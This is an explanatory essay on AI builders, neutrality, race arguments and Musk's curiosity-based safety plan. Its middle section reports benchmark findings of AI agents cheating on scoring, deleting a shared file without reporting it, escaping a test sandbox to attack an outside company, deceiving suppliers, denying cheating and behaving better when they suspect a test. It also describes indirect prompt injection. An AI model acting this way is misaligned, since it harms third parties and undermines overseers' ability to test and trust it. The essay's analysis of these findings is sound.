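# Good AI, Bad AI and the Idea of a Neutral AI

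## Two claims about who builds AI and whether it can be neutral

Public arguments about artificial intelligence often rest on one of two claims. The first is that the main danger lies in which AI people build and who builds it, so good builders or good systems will protect everyone from bad ones. The second is that a developer can build an AI that has no ideology, or that only seeks the truth. Both claims mostly concern language models, which are AI systems that produce text, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A person can hold one claim without the other, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun does.

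LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed both subjects in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expected many groups to make AI gradually more capable, and some of them to make it controllable. If another system then went rogue, he said, people could use the good ones against it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He later applied the same idea to human wrongdoers. He argued that they won't have better technology than good people, so "it's going to be my good AI against your bad AI".

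Fridman also asked about Gemini, which people were criticizing at the time for pictures such as a black George Washington. LeCun answered that AI systems generally pick up biases from the text and images that developers train them on, and that attempts to remove those biases can offend other people by getting history wrong. On whether anyone could build a system with no bias, he said "Absolutely not", and he did not think better engineering would change that. In his view some facts are beyond dispute, but much is opinion or can be worded in more than one way, and "bias is in the eye of the beholder". He therefore wants many different models, for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. LeCun cares a good deal about who builds AI, but he wants there to be many builders, while other people focus on whether the builders are trustworthy. He called the concentration of power in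 a few companies' AI systems a much bigger danger than everything else.

Elon Musk had a similar worry about who builds AI but drew the opposite conclusion about whether it can be neutral. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that he would start "TruthGPT", which he described as "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*. He worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", as Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported. He also accused OpenAI of training it "to lie" and of becoming a closed, for-profit business close to Microsoft, according to Sankaran (2023), in *Elon Musk to launch ‘TruthGPT’ after warning of danger of ‘annihilation’*.

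Three months later, Musk launched xAI. In a public discussion that day, he said he would pause the most advanced AI work if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). In a second talk that week, he said the company's goal was "to build a good AGI" (Fortune, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as smart as a human. He did not want to write moral rules into it. "If you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality", he said, as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk hoped a curious model would not need such rules because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

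The word "truth-seeking" has two meanings in these remarks. When Musk objects that ChatGPT has learned to lie, he is asking for accurate and well-supported answers. When he speaks of an AI that tries to understand the universe, he means a system whose final goal is to discover the truth. A model could answer every question about tax law accurately without having the goal of discovering anything. Musk has continued to use both senses. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle for safe AI was to pursue factual truth as far as possible and to build in curiosity about the universe, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of their conversation.

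Musk has acted on the claim about builders more than once. In a December 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序，并回顾与拉里·佩奇决裂* (2026), he recalled a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk had insisted that humans must still exist in the future alongside machine minds, and Page called him a speciesist. Google then had most of the leading researchers, computing power and money, so Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight, to make sure that at least one important organisation cared about the human future. By 2023 he wanted to counter OpenAI itself. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports second-hand that in August 2026 he told employees of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably pass beyond human control and that SpaceX's AI division must therefore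 build it first. Landymore cannot see why it should matter who comes first if nobody will be in control, and adds that rivals such as Anthropic at least argue that they are the ones to trust.

The claim about builders has stronger and weaker versions. A person might think that good systems will hold bad ones in check, that a responsible company should build the most powerful AI first, or only that a rival should not get there first.

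### How a developer makes a language model

Both claims concern what developers put into a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. If a user types "write to my landlord about the broken boiler", the model returns a letter. It writes the letter one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and adds it to the text.

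The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The developer hides the next word, the model predicts it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right word becomes a little more likely and the wrong ones a little less. LeCun put the typical amount of training text in 2024 at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. For example, a pretrained model gives "salt" a high probability after "add a pinch of" because "salt" often follows that phrase in the recipes it was trained on, not because anyone wrote a rule for it.

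A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which doesn't always help the user. Asked how to get wine out of a carpet, it may continue with another question about carpets, as a page of household queries would. In post-training, the developer then shapes how the model answers, using examples, ratings and written principles. In one method, people write good answers for the model to imitate. In another, they rate several of the model's own answers, and the developer trains a second, usually smaller model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose a user writes that his chest hurts and his arm has gone numb. One draft answer lists possible causes and another tells him to call an ambulance. If the raters prefer the second answer, the model will become more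 likely to give later users that kind of answer. LeCun doesn't much admire these methods, but he credits human feedback with transforming language models.

The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. An online shoe shop might tell its assistant to be cheerful, talk only about orders and pass every refund request to a member of staff. A customer who asks "where is my parcel?" gets a cheerful reply that shows no sign of the other two instructions. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without any new training, so the same model can behave quite differently in two shops, or in the same shop from one day to the next.

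### Three questions that the debate runs together

"Good AI" can mean an AI that does what its developer intended, one whose developer intended the right things, or one that is fair to everybody. People easily mix up these meanings, which raise three separate questions. Can a developer get the intended aims into a system at all? Whose aims should they be? Is there a set of aims that favours nobody?

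Whether an AI takes on its sponsor's aims at all is a question of engineering. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the sponsor of a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can make sure that the result will realise the sponsor's goals. The book made this question famous, and it is the same for kind and cruel sponsors. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats it as a plain case of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's aims match those of the people it is supposed to serve.

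An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. For example, a company might score its customer-service model on the number of complaints it closes, and the model might learn to mark complaints as closed without solving them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) retells a real case from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an AI to get the highest score it could, and it learned to collect points by steering in circles forever instead of finishing the race.

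Anyone watching the boat can see what went wrong, but Alexander describes a less visible version of the problem. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. A system rewarded for acting curious may become curious in the sense the developer intended, or it may acquire a related aim that earned the same rewards. The developer sees the same test results in both cases. Alexander wrote in 2023 that researchers were still trying, without success, to give a system any goal at all with reasonable certainty.

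Misuse is close to the reverse. The AI does what a person wants, but the person wants to do harm, as when a language model writes text messages for a fraudster that sound like they come from a bank. LeCun's own example was a system from Vladimir Putin's government that tries to talk every American into voting for whoever pleases Putin. His two slogans fit the two cases well. The "rogue AI" that needs policing could be a system that has slipped away from its developer's intentions, while the "bad AI" of bad people is working as its owners wish. The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. An AI that follows instructions perfectly would never steer in circles when told to finish the race, but it would also serve the fraudster well. Gabriel argues more generally that if people may use AI to hurt others, its ability to follow human wishes may itself need limits.

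Those limits have to come from somewhere, which raises the question of whose aims an AI should have. Bostrom settles this in passing, in favour of the sponsor. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, treats it as a problem of its own, the normative part of alignment, separate from the technical part of building the chosen values into the AI. The question is hard even when there is only one user. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could act on: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's choices reveal, the preferences the person would have under better conditions, the person's interests, and moral values. If a man who is trying to give up gambling asks his AI assistant for tonight's football odds, following his instruction means giving him the odds, but serving his interests might mean reminding him of his resolution, which he might reasonably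 resent.

The difficulty grows with millions of users, because they disagree about morals and politics. Gabriel argues that letting the AI learn its values by watching people does not remove the need to choose, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour counts and whether to include people who are cruel or fanatical. He also doubts what he calls the simple thesis, the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then add whatever values society settles on. Some training methods may suit some moralities better than others. A system that learns by maximising a total score fits naturally with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It is less clear how to make such a system respect a right that must hold even when breaking it would raise the total.

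Musk offered the pursuit of truth as a way around the question he had raised about "whose morality". Alexander objected that Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal, only less directly. More recently, Musk has named some values outright. According to Huxiu, he said in the December 2026 interview that freedom of action, thought and speech, along with reward according to merit, are worth defending and that people should find a way to instil them in AI. He added that much of the world does not share these ideas.

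Whether any set of aims favours nobody is a different question from whose aims to use. Suppose a country votes on how its AI systems should handle religious questions, and every citizen accepts the vote as a fair way to decide. The resulting model may still suit the majority's religion better than the minority's. Gabriel's proposal is also procedural. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory and write it into machines. People could endorse such principles without thinking they are free of values.

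LeCun says AI cannot be neutral, at least not in a way that everyone would perceive as unbiased. Musk's 2023 plan assumes that it more or less can, with truth as the one aim that takes no side. The neutrality claim also depends on the engineering question, since a developer who found a perfectly neutral set of aims would still have to get them into the model. Someone who puts their trust in good builders doesn't need AI to be neutral, but does need the right people to be in charge and their AI to end up with the aims they intended.

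## Does it matter who builds the AI?

People who say it matters who builds AI usually make one of three arguments. The race argument is that the good side must build the most powerful AI before the bad side does. The defence argument is that many groups will have powerful AI, and the good systems will stop the bad ones. The misuse argument is that AI has no aims of its own, so the danger comes from people who use it against others. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they rest on different premises, some of which conflict.

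### Three arguments and their premises

The race argument has a company version and a national one. Musk used the company version when he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and again when he founded xAI as a counterweight to OpenAI. In the national version, the rivals are the United States and China. The investor Marc Andreessen made that case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his firm a16z. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control a population and means to spread its AI abroad through phone networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" and wanted the West to build as fast as it could.

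The race argument requires that being first bring a lasting advantage, not just a lead of a few months. It also requires that the winner have better aims than the loser, and that the winner's AI carry them out. Most of the public debate is about whose aims are better. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the other two conditions. He accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. His questions suggest that an AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive lead may also be too strong for its owner to control.

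LeCun, who makes the defence argument, doubts that anyone will get far ahead. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal that the United States got the bomb before Hitler or Stalin. LeCun replied that AI will have no such moment because progress is continuous, engineers change jobs and take what they know with them, and the mere news that something is possible persuades others to try it. As an example, he said that other people reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months.

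He therefore pictures defence as routine. In the future he imagines, everybody deals with the digital world through an AI assistant. Putin's propaganda system would have to get past an American voter's assistant, which would be at least as smart and would throw the message out like spam.

The defence argument and the race argument are hard to reconcile. If a lead of a few months is decisive, defenders who are a few months behind cannot hold out, and if they can hold out, coming first matters much less. Andreessen makes both arguments, which are consistent only if the good side is also ahead.

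Most of Andreessen's essay is about other fears, though. He calls it a "category error" to think that AI will decide to kill people. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he writes, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He accepts that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things", and he proposes two remedies. Nearly every harmful use is already a crime, so authorities can prosecute it under existing law. Governments and companies can also use AI to prevent such crimes, since the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. For instance, he suggests countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which let viewers check where a recording came from. He rejects a ban on AI because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and code, and enforcing a ban would take a world government that watched every computer.

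The misuse argument has the advantage of needing no forecast, because fraudsters and hostile governments can already get language models. Its weak premise is the comparison with a toaster. A system can do something its owner never asked for without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. In the game CoastRunners, an AI steering a boat went in circles collecting points when its developers wanted it to finish the race.

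A milder version avoids that premise. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) allows that a very powerful AI might threaten people, but he expects any AI that capable to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If he is wrong, he adds, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. He worries far more about "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". His first argument resembles Musk's hope that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy, and LeCun also makes the second. Both arguments depend on good AI systems, even though Franzen thinks people are the main danger.

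### The dispute of September 2026

All of these arguments came up again in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The episode began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. In a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon's complaint is a problem for the company version of the race argument, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful builder and he had worked at both Anthropic and its main rival. According to Franzen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

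On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted laboratories and governments to cooperate on this and to let in more outside observers. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that says he must be the most annoying chief executive in the country, reports that colleagues at OpenAI, xAI and Google joined him.

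The same essay contained much of the race argument. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. China responded by calling the plan a Cold War script. Bauschard sees a contradiction in the essay, since Amodei warns that AI could escape human control and also wants his own country to stay ahead in building it. On one reading, the two positions are compatible. If chip controls keep China a year or two behind, American companies could spend some of that time on safety without losing the lead. But the plan depends on their doing so, and it gives China little reason to slow down as well.

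Donald Trump argued against any AI slowdown by treating leadership in AI as a race with China that called for very little regulation, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He also said that AI would bring "more good than bad", according to *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026). Some commentators took his side, including Leavy (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instincts are quite often correct.

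Amodei and Trump both want the United States ahead of China. They differ over how likely the winner is to control what it builds, and over how much a hurried race would reduce that chance. Franzen agreed with Trump about extinction but distrusted him. He wrote that the real danger is people using AI against others, and that the administration had supplied the clearest evidence of it yet. In his view, the American government isn't automatically "the good side".

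Each camp also accused the other of self-interest. Garekar writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Andreessen had similarly warned in 2023 that some people who call for AI regulation want the rules to protect them from competitors. But builders who promise protection face the same charge. In The Independent's *AI isn’t falling into the wrong hands*, a researcher who had studied national AI policies for the think tank Chatham House noted that technology executives present good AI as the only way to stop bad AI, "and that, of course, is their AI". This may well be right about their motives, but a company can profit from a sound argument, so the premises still need checking.

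### The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligence, dispute the premise that supporters of a race discuss least, which is that the winner's AI will carry out the winner's aims. On the book's website, under the heading *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they answer "No" to the question of whether the good side should make sure it has the lead.

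Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Researchers would normally learn to fix such a problem through trial and error, but superintelligence leaves no room for error, and engineers understand too little of what goes on inside their systems to get it right without practice. They compare these engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, but neglected the manuals and had an explosion. Nobody has written such a manual for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the builder's good intentions make no difference: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They think everyone will die whoever wins the race, so humanity should stop it, which they think might not even be very hard.

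The claim that it doesn't matter who builds the AI is much stronger than the claim that good people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose two companies, one kind and one greedy, train an AI with the same methods, and each writes down what it wants. If the training reliably produces what the company wrote, it matters a great deal which company finishes first. If the training instead produces some odd aim that happened to earn high scores, the kind company's AI ends up with an odd aim too.

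LeCun had answered this type of argument in his 2024 interview. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually rather than in a single event. In his view, engineers will first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, put guardrails in them, and correct what goes wrong as they go. He compared this with the turbojet. Decades of adjustment made it safe enough for people to fly halfway round the world on two engines, though nobody discovered a general principle that makes jet engines safe. He said engine makers had no separate group for safety because a better engine is also a more reliable one. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everybody.

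Both sides expect mistakes but disagree about whether people will be able to correct them. When an engine breaks up on a test stand, it harms nobody in the air, and the engineers see it happen. LeCun's comparison holds if AI failures are also visible and small when they first occur. Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one AI failure won't be.

LeCun's reply is also limited to one kind of AI. He told Fridman that critics who call language models uncontrollable are right, and he was pinning his hopes on a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would find its answers by optimising an explicit objective, and its designers could write guardrails into that objective. The companies that argued over a slowdown in 2026 were selling language models, so quoting LeCun's optimism in support of their race applies it to systems he did not have in mind.

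Even if we could control AI, it would still matter who builds it. LeCun gave two examples of guardrails, which were to obey humans and not to obey them when that would hurt other humans, "within limits". The builder decides whether to include the exception. Putin's engineers would want an AI that obeys Putin, and if researchers publish a reliable method for making AI obedient, it will work for those engineers too. Who uses the method matters more as the method improves. LeCun would presumably answer that good people will have equally obedient systems, which leads back to the defence argument.

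### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, let t be the chance that the builder's aims take hold in the AI, and g the chance that those aims are good. Assume the two are independent and the result is never good when the aims fail to take hold. The chance of a good result is then t × g.

Replacing a doubtful builder, with g at 0.5, with a much better one, with g at 0.9, raises the chance of a good result by t times the improvement in g. If t is 0.9, the chance rises from 0.45 to 0.81, a gain of 0.36. If t is only 0.1, it rises from 0.05 to 0.09, a gain of 0.04. A better builder therefore helps very little while the methods are poor. Andreessen writes as though t were 1, while Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 0, so they would disagree about how much a good builder matters even if they agreed on which builders were good.

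The formula also covers the worry about obedience, since the chance that bad aims take hold is t × (1 − g). If g is 0.5, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the chance of a good result from 0.05 to 0.45. The chance of an AI that faithfully serves a bad builder rises by the same amount, while the chance of an AI that follows nobody's intentions falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

A race can change both g and t. Suppose that hurrying lets the good side win, which raises g from 0.5 to 0.9, but also cuts t from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of a good result then falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.225, even though the good side won. If hurrying cut t only to 0.4, the chance would rise to 0.36. Much of the September dispute is about a trade-off of this kind, and nobody has real numbers for it.

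t and g are probably not independent, which strengthens the case for trusting good builders. A company that cares about the public may also test its systems more carefully. If choosing that company raises t from 0.1 to 0.3 and g from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a good result rises from 0.05 to 0.27. To answer this, Yudkowsky and Soares have to maintain that no builder, however careful, can raise t far above zero, which is more or less what they say about today's engineers.

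### What tests of cheating show

Nobody can measure t for a superintelligence that does not exist yet. But researchers can measure how well developers get simple intentions into today's models, such as the intention that an AI should do its job without cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated.

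*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

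The results below come from Gray Swan, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
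| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and a customer choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 has good reason to care who built them. But the Google models with cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8% differ more than Astra and Grok do. Google presumably did not want either model to cheat, so the difference must come from how it built and trained each one. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a developer's intentions do not transfer to a model by themselves. At least for models with today's abilities, it fits less well with their stronger claim that the builder's care makes no difference.

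The results also give some support to LeCun's prediction of step-by-step correction. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between 4.1% and 8.0% may not mean much, though a difference between 4% and 50% would.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Earlier audits of such tasks had found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version he listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.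 The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more after a warning than before, so even a plainly stated intention only partly controlled what the models did.

A low rate may also have more than one cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it did 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the scenario was part of a test of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it points to a gap in LeCun's comparison with jet engines, because a turbojet cannot recognise that it is being tested and perform better as a result.

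Most importantly, none of these rates measures whether the builder's aims are good, so they bear on t but not on g. An agent that never cheated would run a fraud as carefully as it would run a payroll. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes something close to this. Each model got $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could, and all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, which has one of the lower cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. All three were arguably serving their owner well, at other people's expense.

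A high cheating rate is more informative than a low one. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This supports the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A rate of 50% is therefore a reason not to trust a model with important work, but a rate of 1% does not show what the model would do for a bad owner or when it did not suspect a test.

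### What the defence argument needs

These findings matter most for the defence argument, because the defenders would be AI systems like these. For good AI to protect people from bad AI, the defenders must be about as capable as the attackers, act in time, work reliably, and not all fail in the same way.

LeCun argues that capabilities will be comparable because ideas spread quickly, and AlphaGo is a fair example. But equal ability is enough to protect people only where defence is no harder than attack. It is probably enough against spam, since an assistant that reads as well as the spammer writes can discard the message. Breaking into computers is often more like burglary, where the burglar needs one open window but the owner has to check them all. Andreessen is right that the same abilities help both sides, but that doesn't mean they help both equally.

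Timing is a similar problem. LeCun describes history as a game of cat and mouse in which every advance meets a countermeasure. But countermeasures usually come after the first attack. That is tolerable if the attack is a wave of scam messages, and much less so if it is an engineered disease, when even AlphaGo's three months would be a long time to wait for a defence.

The companies with the best scores have also had serious reliability failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on the scoring. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The following month, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*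 described a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. AI agents that sometimes attack outside systems are poorly suited to policing.

Defenders also have to resist manipulation, and a model that is good at one part of the job may be bad at another. LeCun's assistant would spend all day reading messages from strangers, some of whom would hide instructions in the text, hoping it would follow them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Faisal reports that the ranking changes on Gray Swan's test of this attack, and that Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest. Attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time.

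Shared failures could undo the advantage of having many defenders. Suppose two AI defenders each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same attack one time in a hundred. If similar training has given them the same blind spot, both miss it one time in ten, and the second defender adds nothing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them did not admit it when asked. This doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, but it is some reason to doubt that different companies' models would catch each other's failures.

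Failures can also spread from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid also tested an AI reviewer, similar to LeCun's AI police, that caught and rejected the cheat. After seeing the rejection, 34% of the agents still cheated.

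## Truth-seeking as a safety plan, and what happened with Grok

LeCun's plan relies on good AI systems to police bad ones, while Elon Musk would rather build an AI that doesn't need policing. When he announced TruthGPT in April 2023, he said it "might be the best path to safety" and was "unlikely to annihilate humans", according to TechCentral.

### Musk's argument, step by step

Musk gave his reasoning in July 2023, around the launch of xAI:

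1. A developer who programs morality into an AI has to choose whose morality.
2. Even well-chosen values might flip into their opposite.
3. The developer should therefore make the AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and leave morality out.
4. A very intelligent and curious AI will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
5. So the AI will keep humanity in existence.

NBC San Diego reported that Musk called the flip an "inversion problem". He also named it after Waluigi, the villainous double of the hero Luigi in the Super Mario video games. To teach an AI to be good, a developer has to give it a precise idea of the difference between good and bad. A small disturbance might then make the AI aim just as precisely at the bad.

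To support his claim that people are interesting, Musk said that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity, according to Fortune.

Musk expanded the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with the mission of understanding it would want intelligence to grow, become more varied and last longer. It would also want to see where humanity goes next. Destroying humanity would give it material for a few more robots much like the ones it already had, he argued, but it would lose everything it could have learned from watching people develop.

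Musk needs the AI to have the right values because he doesn't expect anyone to stay in control of it. He told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that it would be foolish to assume people could control something so much more intelligent than they are. He didn't guarantee that Grok would keep to its mission. He said that "these things are only probabilities", but that trying is better than not trying.

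### Why a curious AI might not look after people

Scott Alexander responded to the 2023 version of the plan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He likes parts of it. He values curiosity himself, finds it "creepy" to program one culture's morality into an AI, and calls understanding the universe a very admirable goal for an AI. But he objects to making that goal the whole safety plan.

His main objection is that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might want to compare the two by letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

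Patel raised a similar objection with Musk, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees and had set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that people could hope for, Musk said that an AI "with the right values" would do better, and that he would tell Grok to remember to expand human consciousness. Musk concedes a good deal here, because he is now relying on the right values as well as curiosity. The reserves don't support his argument much either. They exist because some people care about chimpanzees, while people who were only curious about them have often kept them in laboratories.

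An AI could also lose interest in keeping humans happy. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they had their answer, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI might likewise give humanity a pleasant century and then have nothing more to learn from doing so.

An AI that wants to study people also doesn't need many of them, or need them to be well. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles and run simulations of the rest. Ordinary statistics supports his point about numbers. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who hold some opinion to within about three percentage points, and a sample of a million gets within about a tenth of a point, whether the whole population is ten million or eight billion. For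 most questions about people, then, the AI would learn almost nothing more by studying the last few billion.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on their book's website, that a superintelligence devoted to truth would be deadly, because people who are happy, healthy and free are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. People do produce some truths, but such an AI would put the same land, energy and matter to another use, such as a telescope or a computer, if that would produce more.

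One reply, from Musk's 2026 remarks, is that the extra robots would be few and nearly identical, while human history is unique, so the AI would lose more knowledge than it gained. This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, since nobody can learn where a civilisation is heading from a sample of 1,000 people. But Patel noticed that it assumes the replacements would be dull. An AI could make a million varieties of robot, or turn the Earth into something stranger than either robots or people. Even if Musk is right, the AI only has a reason to keep some human society going. It has no reason to keep that society large, free or happy, and it would find wars and plagues interesting too.

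### What counts as interesting

The argument also depends on an AI finding the same things interesting as Musk does. Alexander would like to think that people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, because they are more complex and harder to predict. But the most unpredictable thing about people might be how their fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

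Formal definitions of interest also have odd results. Suppose an AI measures how interesting something is by how much information it contains. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, the base-two logarithm of 26. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. By this measure, a page of random letters is more than four times as interesting as a page of *Hamlet*. Alexander describes a version of this worry in which an AI behaves well in training and later replaces people with random noise.

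Something similar has happened on a small scale. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded an AI for encountering things it could not predict, and put it in a maze. When they added a television whose channels changed at random, the AI took much longer to find its way out, because it could keep getting rewards by watching the television.

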